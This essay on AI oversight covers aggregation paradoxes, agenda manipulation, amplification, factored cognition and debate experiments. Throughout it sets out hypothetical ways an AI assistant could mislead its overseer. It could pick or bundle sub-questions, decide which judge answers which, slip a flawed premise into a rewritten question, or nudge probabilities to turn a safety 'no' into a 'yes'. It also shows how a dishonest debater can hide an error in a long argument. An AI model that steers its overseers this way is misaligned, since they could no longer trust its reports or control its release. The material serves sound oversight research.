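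*Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) suggests that it also matters when people rank the options. If people first settle the agenda and then rank only the options on it, the requirements that prevent agenda manipulation lead to a result like Kenneth Arrow's theorem, in which only dictatorial rules meet the requirements. If people rank all the admissible options at the same time as they propose an agenda, many rules that treat everyone equally can resist manipulation. However, these rules sometimes end in a stalemate, declaring a tie between two options even when everyone prefers the same one.

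### How often splitting reverses the answer, and whether it should

Nobody has good data on how often the doctrinal paradox occurs, so estimates come from probability models. Liu and Xia (2021) explain in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* that courts and other classic settings make few decisions of this kind and often keep the details private.

Suppose a committee considers two premises, both true, and each member judges each premise correctly with the same probability, independently of the other members and of their own answer to the other premise. If that probability is above one half, a large committee will almost certainly accept each premise. But a member accepts the conclusion only if they accept both premises. With a probability of 0.6 for each premise, that happens only 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so a large committee will almost certainly reject the conclusion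 in a direct vote. List proved in 2005 that, as the committee grows, this paradox becomes almost certain if the probability is between one half and about 0.71 (the square root of one half), and disappears if it is higher. With five premises, the upper cutoff would be about 0.87.

In this model, the premise-based procedure gives the right answer whenever the paradox occurs in a large committee. If the conclusion is false, the paradox becomes increasingly rare as the committee grows. Splitting the question may therefore have corrected a mistake, so a reversal is not evidence of manipulation.

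Liu and Xia extended the analysis to any number of premises. They allowed members' underlying leanings to be correlated, as long as the random noise in their answers was independent. As the group grows, the chance of a paradox stays at zero, shrinks towards zero, or settles at a positive level. For example, it shrinks very fast if 64 percent of people tend to accept both premises and 12 percent tend towards each of the other three combinations of answers. If all four combinations are equally likely, the chance rises from about 9 percent for a committee of three to about 25 percent for a very large one.

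Alabert and Farré (2018) used a similar model in *The doctrinal paradox* to compare the procedures' errors. These are their figures for a committee of 11. A "correct yes" means accepting the conclusion when both premises are true, and a "false yes" means accepting it when only one is true.

| Chance that a member judges a premise correctly | Correct yes: premise-based | Correct yes: conclusion-based | False yes: premise-based | False yes: conclusion-based |
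|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 17% | 19% | 3% |
| 75% | 93% | 66% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

If both kinds of error count equally, the premise-based procedure is always better in this model. But it produces more yes answers, including more false ones. At 75 percent competence, the conclusion-based procedure is better once the committee gives a false yes about 11 times as much weight as a false no. The threshold is about 2.6 times at 60 percent competence and about 64 times at 90 percent. A company that considers releasing a dangerous model much worse than delaying a safe one could therefore have good reason to ask its reviewers the whole question, particularly if they are not very reliable on the parts.

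These calculations take the premises as given, so they do not cover cases where the assistant chose the wrong premises. They also treat errors as independent, which is a poor assumption for AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. The models mostly made the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar problem in panels of commercial models.

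### Is it hard to find the right agenda?

Computer scientists have asked whether manipulation might be possible in principle but too hard to compute. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) showed that the outcome of the premise-based procedure is easy to compute, but that deciding whether a member could gain by misreporting their judgments is NP-complete. No known method efficiently solves all large cases of such a problem.

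Choosing the agenda can be even harder. De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, studied a rule under which a group adopts the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with its members' answers, counted across all questions. In the contract case, with questions about the contract, the breach and the verdict, each judge's set of answers has four disagreements in total, so there is a three-way tie. Adding a question about whether the first two answers match breaks the tie against the plaintiff, even though its answer follows from the others.

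De Haan proved that deciding whether a setter can get a chosen conclusion by adding or removing questions is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking whether one proposed agenda would work can require solving an NP-complete problem. But de Haan warns that these are worst-case results, which show only that no efficient method works in every case. Many cases in practice may still be easy.

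One kind of agenda control is easy in most random cases. *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies a chair who groups issues and makes the committee accept or reject each group whole. Suppose five members are considering three applications for tax reductions. Two members oppose all three, and each of the others supports a different pair. If the members vote on each application separately, each gets only two votes and all three fail. If the chair puts all three to a single vote, the three members who support two of the applications vote yes, and all three pass.

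Finding a grouping that passes every issue is NP-hard in the worst case. Alon and colleagues then studied random opinions, where each member agrees with the chair on each issue with a fixed probability. If that probability is at least one half and there are enough issues, a grouping that wins the chair every issue almost always exists, and a computer can find it quickly. At exactly one half, the chair would win only about half the issues without grouping. If the probability is below one half, and the committee is not tiny compared with the number of issues, the chair almost certainly cannot win even one issue by grouping. In that case, the committee's disagreement with the chair protects it much more than the difficulty of the computation does.

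Agendas in practice are also often short. An assistant with ten optional sub-questions can choose among 1,024 sets, and a computer can try them all. Software can help with larger problems. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* provides an open-source program, tested on standard voting data, for finding useful lies and bribes under several rules, but the program does not find useful agendas.

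These results assume that the setter already knows how people will answer, and finding that out is probably the bigger problem. A human chair often has to guess, but an assistant that works with AI judges might be able to test its questions on copies of those judges first.

### From committees to a single overseer

Some AI oversight already uses committees. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) scores AI models with a panel of three AI judges, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which decide each assertion by majority vote. The Gemini and Claude judges disagreed on 22.1 percent of the verdicts. A company might use such a panel to check a safety case and require every assertion to pass. If each judge rejected a different assertion, every assertion would still pass by two votes to one, and the panel would approve a case that each judge would have rejected as a whole.

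Splitting a question can turn judges into a committee even if they never vote, because in a tree of sub-questions each judge may answer only one, and the system combines their answers. Suppose an assistant gives each of the three experts in the release table a single question. If expert 1 gets the question about capability, expert 2 the one about instructions and expert 3 the one about safeguards, all three say yes. But expert 1 would say no to the question about instructions. Of the six ways to hand out the questions, two produce three yeses, even though every expert thinks the model has a problem. The assistant can therefore influence the result by choosing who answers which question. If the judges are copies of one model with the same information, they will disagree less, but they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

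The majority paradoxes cannot arise when a single overseer answers every question consistently. An overseer who says yes to every premise, and agrees that the premises imply the conclusion, accepts the conclusion too. Switching to an equivalent agenda does not change the overseer's conclusions either, because one person's complete and consistent answers to one agenda settle their answers to the other. So Dietrich's theorem and the doctrinal paradox do not show that an assistant can manipulate a perfectly coherent overseer who has a definite view on everything.

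Overseers are usually unsure, and a yes-or-no question makes them round their probability to a yes or a no. Suppose an overseer gives each of five independent premises a probability of 0.8 and says yes to anything above 0.5. They would say yes to each premise, but the probability that all five are true is only about 0.33 (0.8^5), so they would say no if asked directly whether all five were true. The answer reverses even though there is only one overseer and their probabilities are coherent.

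Dietrich and List show that this problem has the same source as the committee paradoxes. In their comparison, possible states of the world replace the voters, and a proposition's probability replaces its share of the vote. If the three rows of the release table are instead possibilities that one overseer considers equally likely, each of the first three propositions has a probability of two thirds. An overseer who accepts any proposition with a probability above one half will then accept all three, despite being certain that they are not all true. The lottery paradox in philosophy is similar. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone can reasonably believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that every ticket will.

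A stricter threshold only makes the problem take longer to appear. If the overseer requires a probability of 0.95, seventeen independent premises at 0.96 each will all pass, although the probability that they are all true is just under one half. Dietrich and List proved that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs can do all of the following:

- work for any coherent set of probabilities
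- always give consistent and complete beliefs
- decide each proposition by its own probability alone
- leave certainties as they are.

If the rule can leave some questions open but must accept whatever follows from the beliefs it accepts, the only threshold that works is complete certainty.

The remedy is to round only at the end. The overseer reports 0.8 for each premise instead of "yes", and the system multiplies the numbers to get 0.33. If the premises are not independent, the overseer can give the probability of the first, then the probability of the second if the first is true, then the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. The product of these numbers is the probability that all the premises are true. A coherent overseer will get the same result regardless of the order of the premises.

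Skipping those conditional questions can be a serious mistake. If the system has only a probability of 0.8 for each of five premises, the probability that they are all true could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the premises are either all true or all false, for instance because they all depend on the same test being valid. It is 0 if exactly one of them must be false and each is equally likely to be the false one. In a tree of separate judges, a judge that sees only one premise may lack the information to assess how it depends on the others.

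Carrying probabilities forward also does not correct the overseer's errors. If the right figure for each of the five independent premises is 0.8 but the overseer says 0.9, the product rises from 0.33 to 0.59, and the final answer changes from no to yes. An assistant could therefore reverse the answer by making each premise look only slightly more likely than it is.

The probabilities must also be for the right propositions. In the central bank example, the probability that GDP will grow and that growth implies inflation is only a lower bound on the probability that prices will rise, because prices might rise without growth. In the release case, the error goes the other way. Even if the model almost certainly passed every agreed test, the probability that it is safe may be lower.

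## The case for breaking hard questions into easier ones

Some questions are too big to judge without splitting them, even though splitting can mislead an overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of economic policy and the security of a large computer network, which no single person can understand well enough to say whether an AI is handling them well. A developer who can't judge the AI's work directly will be tempted to train it on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. An AI that gets very good at raising that score may do so by manipulating users. Advocates of decomposition want people to keep judging how well the AI does the actual task, by splitting that judgment into pieces they can manage.

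The simplest argument for splitting a question is that small questions are easier to answer. An engineer may be able to check in an afternoon whether a particular way around a model's safeguards still works, but nobody can check that quickly whether the model is safe. Splitting also leaves a record of separate answers, so if the release goes badly, the company can look for the one that was wrong. That is hard to do with one person's overall impression. A judge who sees only one piece is also hard to win over with a good story about the whole. The engineer who tests the safeguard doesn't need to know that the launch is next week, or that the model did brilliantly in its trial runs. And if people have to approve every step, a bad conclusion has to get past many of them. Advocates don't claim that this guarantees a sound conclusion, but they think it is a better starting point than training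 an AI on results alone and hoping that it reasons well.

### Amplification as a loop

Iterated amplification turns this into a way of training. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, four processes run side by side:

1. A person takes a question, thinks of a useful sub-question and puts it to a copy of the AI. After reading the reply, the person asks another. After a fixed number of these, the person answers the original question.
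2. A second model learns to imitate the person, by predicting both the sub-questions and the final answers.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and works through many more questions with the help of copies of the AI.
4. The AI trains on the resulting questions and answers, so that it learns to answer in one go what had taken a team.

At first the AI's replies are random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. The AI learns those easy answers, and the person can then use them to answer slightly harder questions. The AI learns those answers too, and the process repeats. If each question leads to two sub-questions, the number of helpers behind an answer doubles with each round and passes a million after 20 rounds.

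The person's goals get into the AI through which sub-questions they ask and how they combine the replies. These choices implicitly define a good answer, and the AI gets no separate definition. But the AI trains only on sessions in which a model imitating the person chose the sub-questions, and Christiano and colleagues note that a very sophisticated AI might take over finding sub-questions altogether.

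After training, the model answers the question directly, without a record of the sub-questions. It may have reached its answer in a way quite unlike how the person split the question.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, the AI got a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 64 shuffles. A natural way to split a question about 16 shuffles is to ask where the item is after 8, and then where an item in that position goes after 8 more. The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while the other AI needed tens of millions of solved questions. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

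### A tree of copies

Factored cognition is the more general idea that people or machines could do complicated thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought (2020), a non-profit that ran experiments on it, describes the aim as making each step easier to check and automate.

The ideal form of this approach is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a woman has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. When she asks it something, she is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, without end. *Humans Consulting HCH*, the essay that introduced the name, offers this as the best precise model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also calls it pretty problematic.

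In HCH, every question below the first comes from a copy of the person at the top, so nobody with other aims chooses the questions. The copies can still choose badly, because each has limited time and knows only what its question says. If a copy far down the tree discovers something that should change the original question, the copy above may not pass it on, because it asked about something else.

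### Books and biased questions

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a simplified form of amplification on whole books at OpenAI. A program cut each book into chunks, and a version of GPT-3 summarised the chunks, then summarised the summaries until one was left. The people who trained the model compared short summaries with the short texts behind them, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data from people who had read whole books would cost over 50 times as much per example. A reader who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could also trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

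For the main test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. People who had read the books gave over 5 percent of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, the same score as some human summaries, but the model's average was well below the average for human summaries. The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step because errors built up from one step to the next.

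Some errors could arise in steps that looked fine. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge who saw only that passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which resentment builds over a whole book through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

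Wu and colleagues also found that moving the cuts at random changed the summaries significantly, even with the same book and model. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (around 1,500 words) at a time. Later models can read a whole book, so a novel no longer has to be cut up for the model, but the human judges would still need that help.

Some evidence from AI systems supports the claim that separated judges are harder to sway. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model closely related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model either reasoned step by step or wrote sub-questions, such as what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is and how big a pouch is. It answered the sub-questions either in one conversation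 or each in a fresh one where it couldn't see the original question. The researchers also added biases to the prompts, such as a user's suggested answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy lost to the bias |
|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | 10.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 11.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one conversation | 85.6% | 16.0 points |
| Sub-questions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 3.6 points |

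Keeping the sub-questions separate protected the answer from bias in the prompt, which splitting the question alone did not do, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about four points. The model still saw the biased prompt when it wrote the sub-questions and when it gave its final answer, so the bias could have affected either step, but it did little harm in this test.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also slipped mistakes into the reasoning. The final answer changed 33.6 percent of the time with separate sub-questions, compared with 9.6 percent for step-by-step reasoning. They count this in favour of decomposition because it suggests that the written reasoning produces the answer. This sensitivity probably also means that a badly chosen sub-question does more damage.

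### Judges who see one step

Ought ran an experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. In both cases, the expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming that all the subclaims were true. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed, so each estimate was rounded to a pass or fail along the way instead of only at the end.

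The 49 arguments had 207 steps and 1,552 judgments in total. Judges who saw only the bare claim could not tell true from false. Using separate judgments on each step, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the verdict depended on whether Ought used the typical judge or the most sceptical one, and on the threshold for accepting a claim. Ought chose these settings afterwards to keep false acceptances rare, and a different choice gave an accuracy of 55 percent.

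With one middling choice, nine false claims were accepted. In eight of those cases, the judges did not notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message was reaching the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim covered that difference. The second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

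In the release case, nobody asked the overseer whether passing the tests would mean the model was safe. Ought did ask its judges the corresponding question at the top of every argument, and they still missed the gap.

Separation also did some harm. It protected judges from a misleading account of the whole text, but it also kept them from using the whole text to correct a misleading quotation. In one case, two quotations that called a film's characters "kids" and "brats" were used to support a false claim that the film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, far too much to fit in a rebuttal of about 200. Ought describes the general pattern as a quotation that makes a false claim look more than 60 percent likely, when someone who read the full text would put it below 10 percent.

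Ought called the study exploratory and suggested letting the second expert explain the objection in words, but had not yet tested this.

### When the parts do not settle the whole

Decomposition works only if the answers to the sub-questions, together with the rule for combining them, settle the original question. Arithmetic problems can meet this condition. For example, anyone who knows 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 can add them to get 12 × 17. The shuffling problem meets it too.

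*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses an AI model to split a question written in ordinary language and answer the parts that don't depend on other parts. The model then writes a shorter question that takes those answers as given and is supposed to have the same answer as the original. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the average score on six sets of problems rose from 73.7 for step-by-step reasoning to 80.8 for this system. On HotpotQA, whose questions require putting several facts together, the score rose from 67.2 to 80.6.

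One of the failures they report began with the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?" (A genus is a group of related species.) The model split it in two:

- Is Cypress a genus?
- Is Ajuga a genus?

This split is sound, because the answer to the original question is yes only if the answers to both smaller questions are yes. But the model answered yes to the first question, even though its source text gave the genus as *Cupressus*. Ajuga is a genus, so the model concluded that both were, when the correct answer was no.

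The rewriting made this worse by turning the mistake into a premise. The second sub-question became "Cypress is a genus, Is Ajuga a genus?" That asks only about Ajuga, so a judge who checks it carefully will agree that the answer is yes. The judge is no longer asked whether Cypress is a genus, which was the half of the original question that mattered. No one intended this, but an assistant could do the same thing to an overseer by asking, "Now that the safeguards are fixed, did the model follow its instructions in the trial runs?"

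Something similar happened with a question about the executive producer of a film with music by Jerry Goldsmith. The answer to the first sub-question listed four films. After rewriting, the second sub-question was only "Who is the executive producer?", with no mention of those films, and the model named the wrong person.

Teng and colleagues say that flawed splits are common in practice and that their system can't detect them. They also conclude that a flawed structure can be worse than no structure, but their evidence is thin. On 1,000 maths problems, the system got 82.9 percent right without any split and 82.7 percent with a split that ignored how the parts depended on one another, a difference of about two problems.

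### Who chooses the split

In these experiments, fixed programs, experts who had read the whole review, or the same AI that answered the question decided how to split it. None of the splits came from someone who could not answer the question. An overseer who needs an assistant is in a worse position, because it is harder to see what an answer depends on without understanding the question.

Ought's staff also ran a relay closer to this situation, in which participants took turns at a mathematical programming puzzle, with a few minutes each and a shared document for notes. By one participant's account, people spent most of their turn catching up and often repeated one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

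The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the hard part is dividing up intellectual work and fitting the pieces back together, and that people are bad at it. He thinks anyone who has worked in a company should have expected this difficulty. For example, a business owner may know what a contract should achieve but not know the law, while a lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the two of them together, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of money to close that gap. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But an oversight method has to divide nearly every question it is used on, at every level, and one bad split can spoil every answer that depends on it.

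Choosing sub-questions may also be hard to delegate because people usually find good questions by working on a problem, getting an answer and seeing what to ask next. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer adds 10 percent to someone's understanding. After 20 answers, they understand the problem nearly 7 times as well as at the start (1.1^20), and after 100, almost 14,000 times as well. This compounding could let one person with a year get somewhere that a tree of people with an hour each could not. The person at the top could ask a helper how best to split the question, but if finding out requires working on the problem, that request may be as hard as the original question.

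This also makes it harder to limit the assistant's power. A committee chair gains extra power by choosing proposals one vote at a time, and an assistant would lose the equivalent power if it had to submit all its sub-questions in advance. But its sub-questions would also be worse if good ones depend on earlier answers.

Other alignment researchers have replied to Wentworth that copies of one AI model should have fewer conflicting interests than a company's staff. They added that developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the second point but said that supporters should then put it at the centre of their plans and test it on people. Supporters also pointed out that a tree of AI copies could be vastly larger than any organisation, and Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get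 worse at solving problems this way as they grow. One supporter had predicted that the relay would go badly, and would have been more hopeful if each person had been given half an hour. The supporters' replies are reasonable, but they mostly concern how well the copies work together, and a team that works well together can still answer the wrong sub-questions.

The overseer may not have to work out how to split a hard question, only to recognise a good split when an assistant proposes one. Few people would think of proving that there are infinitely many primes by asking whether any finite list of primes lets you construct a prime that isn't on it. Once someone suggests that question, it is fairly easy to see that a yes would settle the matter. Checking the split is harder for a question like "Is this model safe to release?" A proof has strict rules for whether the conclusion follows, but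 here the overseer would have to notice what the assistant had left out. Ought's judges missed such gaps even in arguments about a single film review.

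## The case that an opponent keeps the question honest

Debate gives the job of noticing a bad split to a second AI system, which is about as capable as the first and is rewarded for finding faults. In the release case, this rival could win by pointing out that the three sub-questions would not catch a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. The overseer would not have to think of this objection, only to see that it is right once the rival raises it. An assistant that expects the objection would do better to include the missing sub-question from the start.

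Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage over iterated amplification, where a person, or a model imitating one, has to come up with the sub-questions. In a debate, the opponent looks for the most damaging sub-question, so debate could still work when no human would have thought of it. They also suggest telling the judge to punish a misleading argument once the other side has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered.

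An opponent also ends the monopoly on proposals that gave Romer and Rosenthal's setter so much power. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, someone asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. If that were the only proposal, the judge could not tell whether Alice had left out somewhere better, but Bob can name any other place, and he says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, Alice can be sure of winning only by opening with the best one. Nobody has to list every destination or argument. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but either could have if it would have changed the result.

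### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to check all 64, so the rules require Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

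| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | 57 |

The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, so Alice loses. Apart from some addition, this is the judge's only calculation. The number of rounds grows so slowly that 30 would be enough for a billion numbers. If Alice had said 18 at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

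### What a limited judge can decide

The general result uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need. The judge in the theorem is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence that the judge can check, the judge can handle the problems in the class NP. A large sudoku, for example, may be hard to solve but is easy to check.

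An opponent who can reply lets the judge decide whether there is a claim that survives every possible objection. Each further round of replies lets the judge decide harder problems. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and it includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The judge's position is similar to that of an amateur watching two Go masters, who can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

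Optimal play may require unlimited computing power, which real debaters won't have. The proof also uses a judge chosen to suit the problem who never makes a mistake, whereas a person may reject a sound argument because its conclusion seems wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore call these results analogies. The more important limit for agenda control is that the theorem takes the question as given and assumes it has a definite right answer, so it offers no protection if someone has already replaced the overseer's question.

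### Misleading with true evidence

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues tested whether an opponent protects a judge from something like paltering. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. Neither could lie about a pixel. But one program had to argue for the wrong digit, and it could pick true pixels that made a 4 look like a 9.

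The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when shown six random pixels. When the six pixels came from a debate in which the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, averaged over who went first. The figures below show how often the honest player won under different rules.

| Rules | Honest player goes first | Liar goes first |
|---|---|---|
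| 4 pixels, liar can change its story | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 pixels, liar names a digit first | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar can change its story | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, liar names a digit first | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Going second gave the honest player an advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could adapt, but only about 3 when it could not. Committee chairs also have less power if they must announce the whole agenda in advance. Irving and colleagues suggest other ways to deal with speaking order, such as having both debaters speak at once or running each debate a second time with the order reversed.

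The rules about evidence also affected the results. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so the honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Ought's experiment had a similar problem, because its second expert could answer a misleading argument only with quotations. The digit game did not test how well debate works when the framing is in dispute, because everyone agreed on the question and the ten possible answers.

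### Who frames the argument

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debate with people in 2019 and 2020. They took questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one using any argument, honest or not. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

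Their early debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater could dodge a question by pretending not to understand it, or change the subject by asking a new one. Often the dishonest debater also broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. The honest debater knew the right answer and had every reason to expose the bad breakdown, but the debate tended to go badly if they ended up attacking it instead of building their own case.

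The team responded by having both debaters give their answers and supporting claims at the same time, so that neither went first, and then object to each other's. The next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and the round after that with one disputed part of it. Whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

It therefore mattered who chose the claim to pursue. For a while the team gave that choice to the dishonest debater, as a harder test. When they instead let a randomly selected debater choose, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same point and the debate might never end. So they required debaters to give up a few points for the right to choose.

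True claims could still mislead when taken together, because the honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute and none of them was wrong. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given the sub-questions and replies so far. In the release case, the rival could then accept all three yeses and argue about whether they show that the model is safe. Of the team's changes, this one gives an opponent the most direct way to challenge a choice of questions.

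### Pinning down a word

A debater can also use one word in two senses. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes either count, the dishonest one can defend the first by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7. Each count is right if "between" includes both ends, but then the ranges overlap and 5 is counted twice.

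This is easy to spot in a short example, but it was harder in the physics debates. "The iceberg" might or might not include the air inside it, and "displacement" had several meanings. Judges had little time, and the debaters had only a few hundred characters to clarify what they meant. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because the honest debater was bound to be ambiguous sometimes too.

The team's solution was *cross-examination*. When an AI debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what a word meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second count is wrong. If it answers that 5 belongs to both ranges, the two counts don't add up to the total. If copies give different answers,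 the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, again with perfect debaters, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. People can't be copied, so for human debates the team proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the argument.

Cross-examination clarifies what the debaters mean, but the overseer's question can also be vague. The team therefore used a "question-definer", a person who did not see the debate and told the debaters what the puzzle meant. They wanted to avoid arguments about definitions, which they regarded as mostly a by-product of their set-up. That is sensible for a physics puzzle, but much of the disagreement over "Is this model safe to release?" may be about what counts as safe, and the question-definer would have a good deal of power over the answer.

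### Errors that nobody can find

The team then found a problem that its rules could not fix. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The team called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

A puzzle in logic shows how it works. Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks an unrelated statement, A, which both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

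- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The two claims together do imply F, so the split is valid. But F is false, so exactly one of the claims must be false, and Bob has no idea which, so he has to guess. Alice can split either claim again with a new statement, and if Bob guessed right the first time, exactly one of the two new claims is false. After ten rounds, he has only 1 chance in 1,024 of having picked the false claim every time, and otherwise he ends up disputing something true.

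Bob can protest that he knows F is false for some other reason. But Alice can say the same about his argument, and a judge who checks a few steps of either argument will probably find nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano's team believed that they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments often looked similar because they were also long and could fail at any of many steps. The team concluded that a judge could trust a long argument only if random checks would be likely to find any mistake. This weakens the case for debate. A debater who splits a question misleadingly is supposed to lose because the opponent exposes the split, but here the opponent can be sure that there is a mistake and still be unable to show it to the judge.

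### Winning without finding the error

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by not letting the debaters choose how to split the question. They argue about whether one of them correctly carried out a procedure that all sides knew at the start, so whoever wrote the procedure has already supplied the split. The honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to carry out the procedure. The number of human judgments also stays the same however long the procedure is, so a person could help train an AI to write long contracts by looking at a few sentences of each.

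However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works. An opponent may not be necessary for some procedures. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols of this type with only one AI.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets the debaters split questions as they go. Alice, the prover, splits the question into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right.

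Bob therefore doesn't have to find the mistake. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. The main claim can still be certainly false, just as five premises can each be 80 percent likely even though they can't all be true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points and she gains very little.

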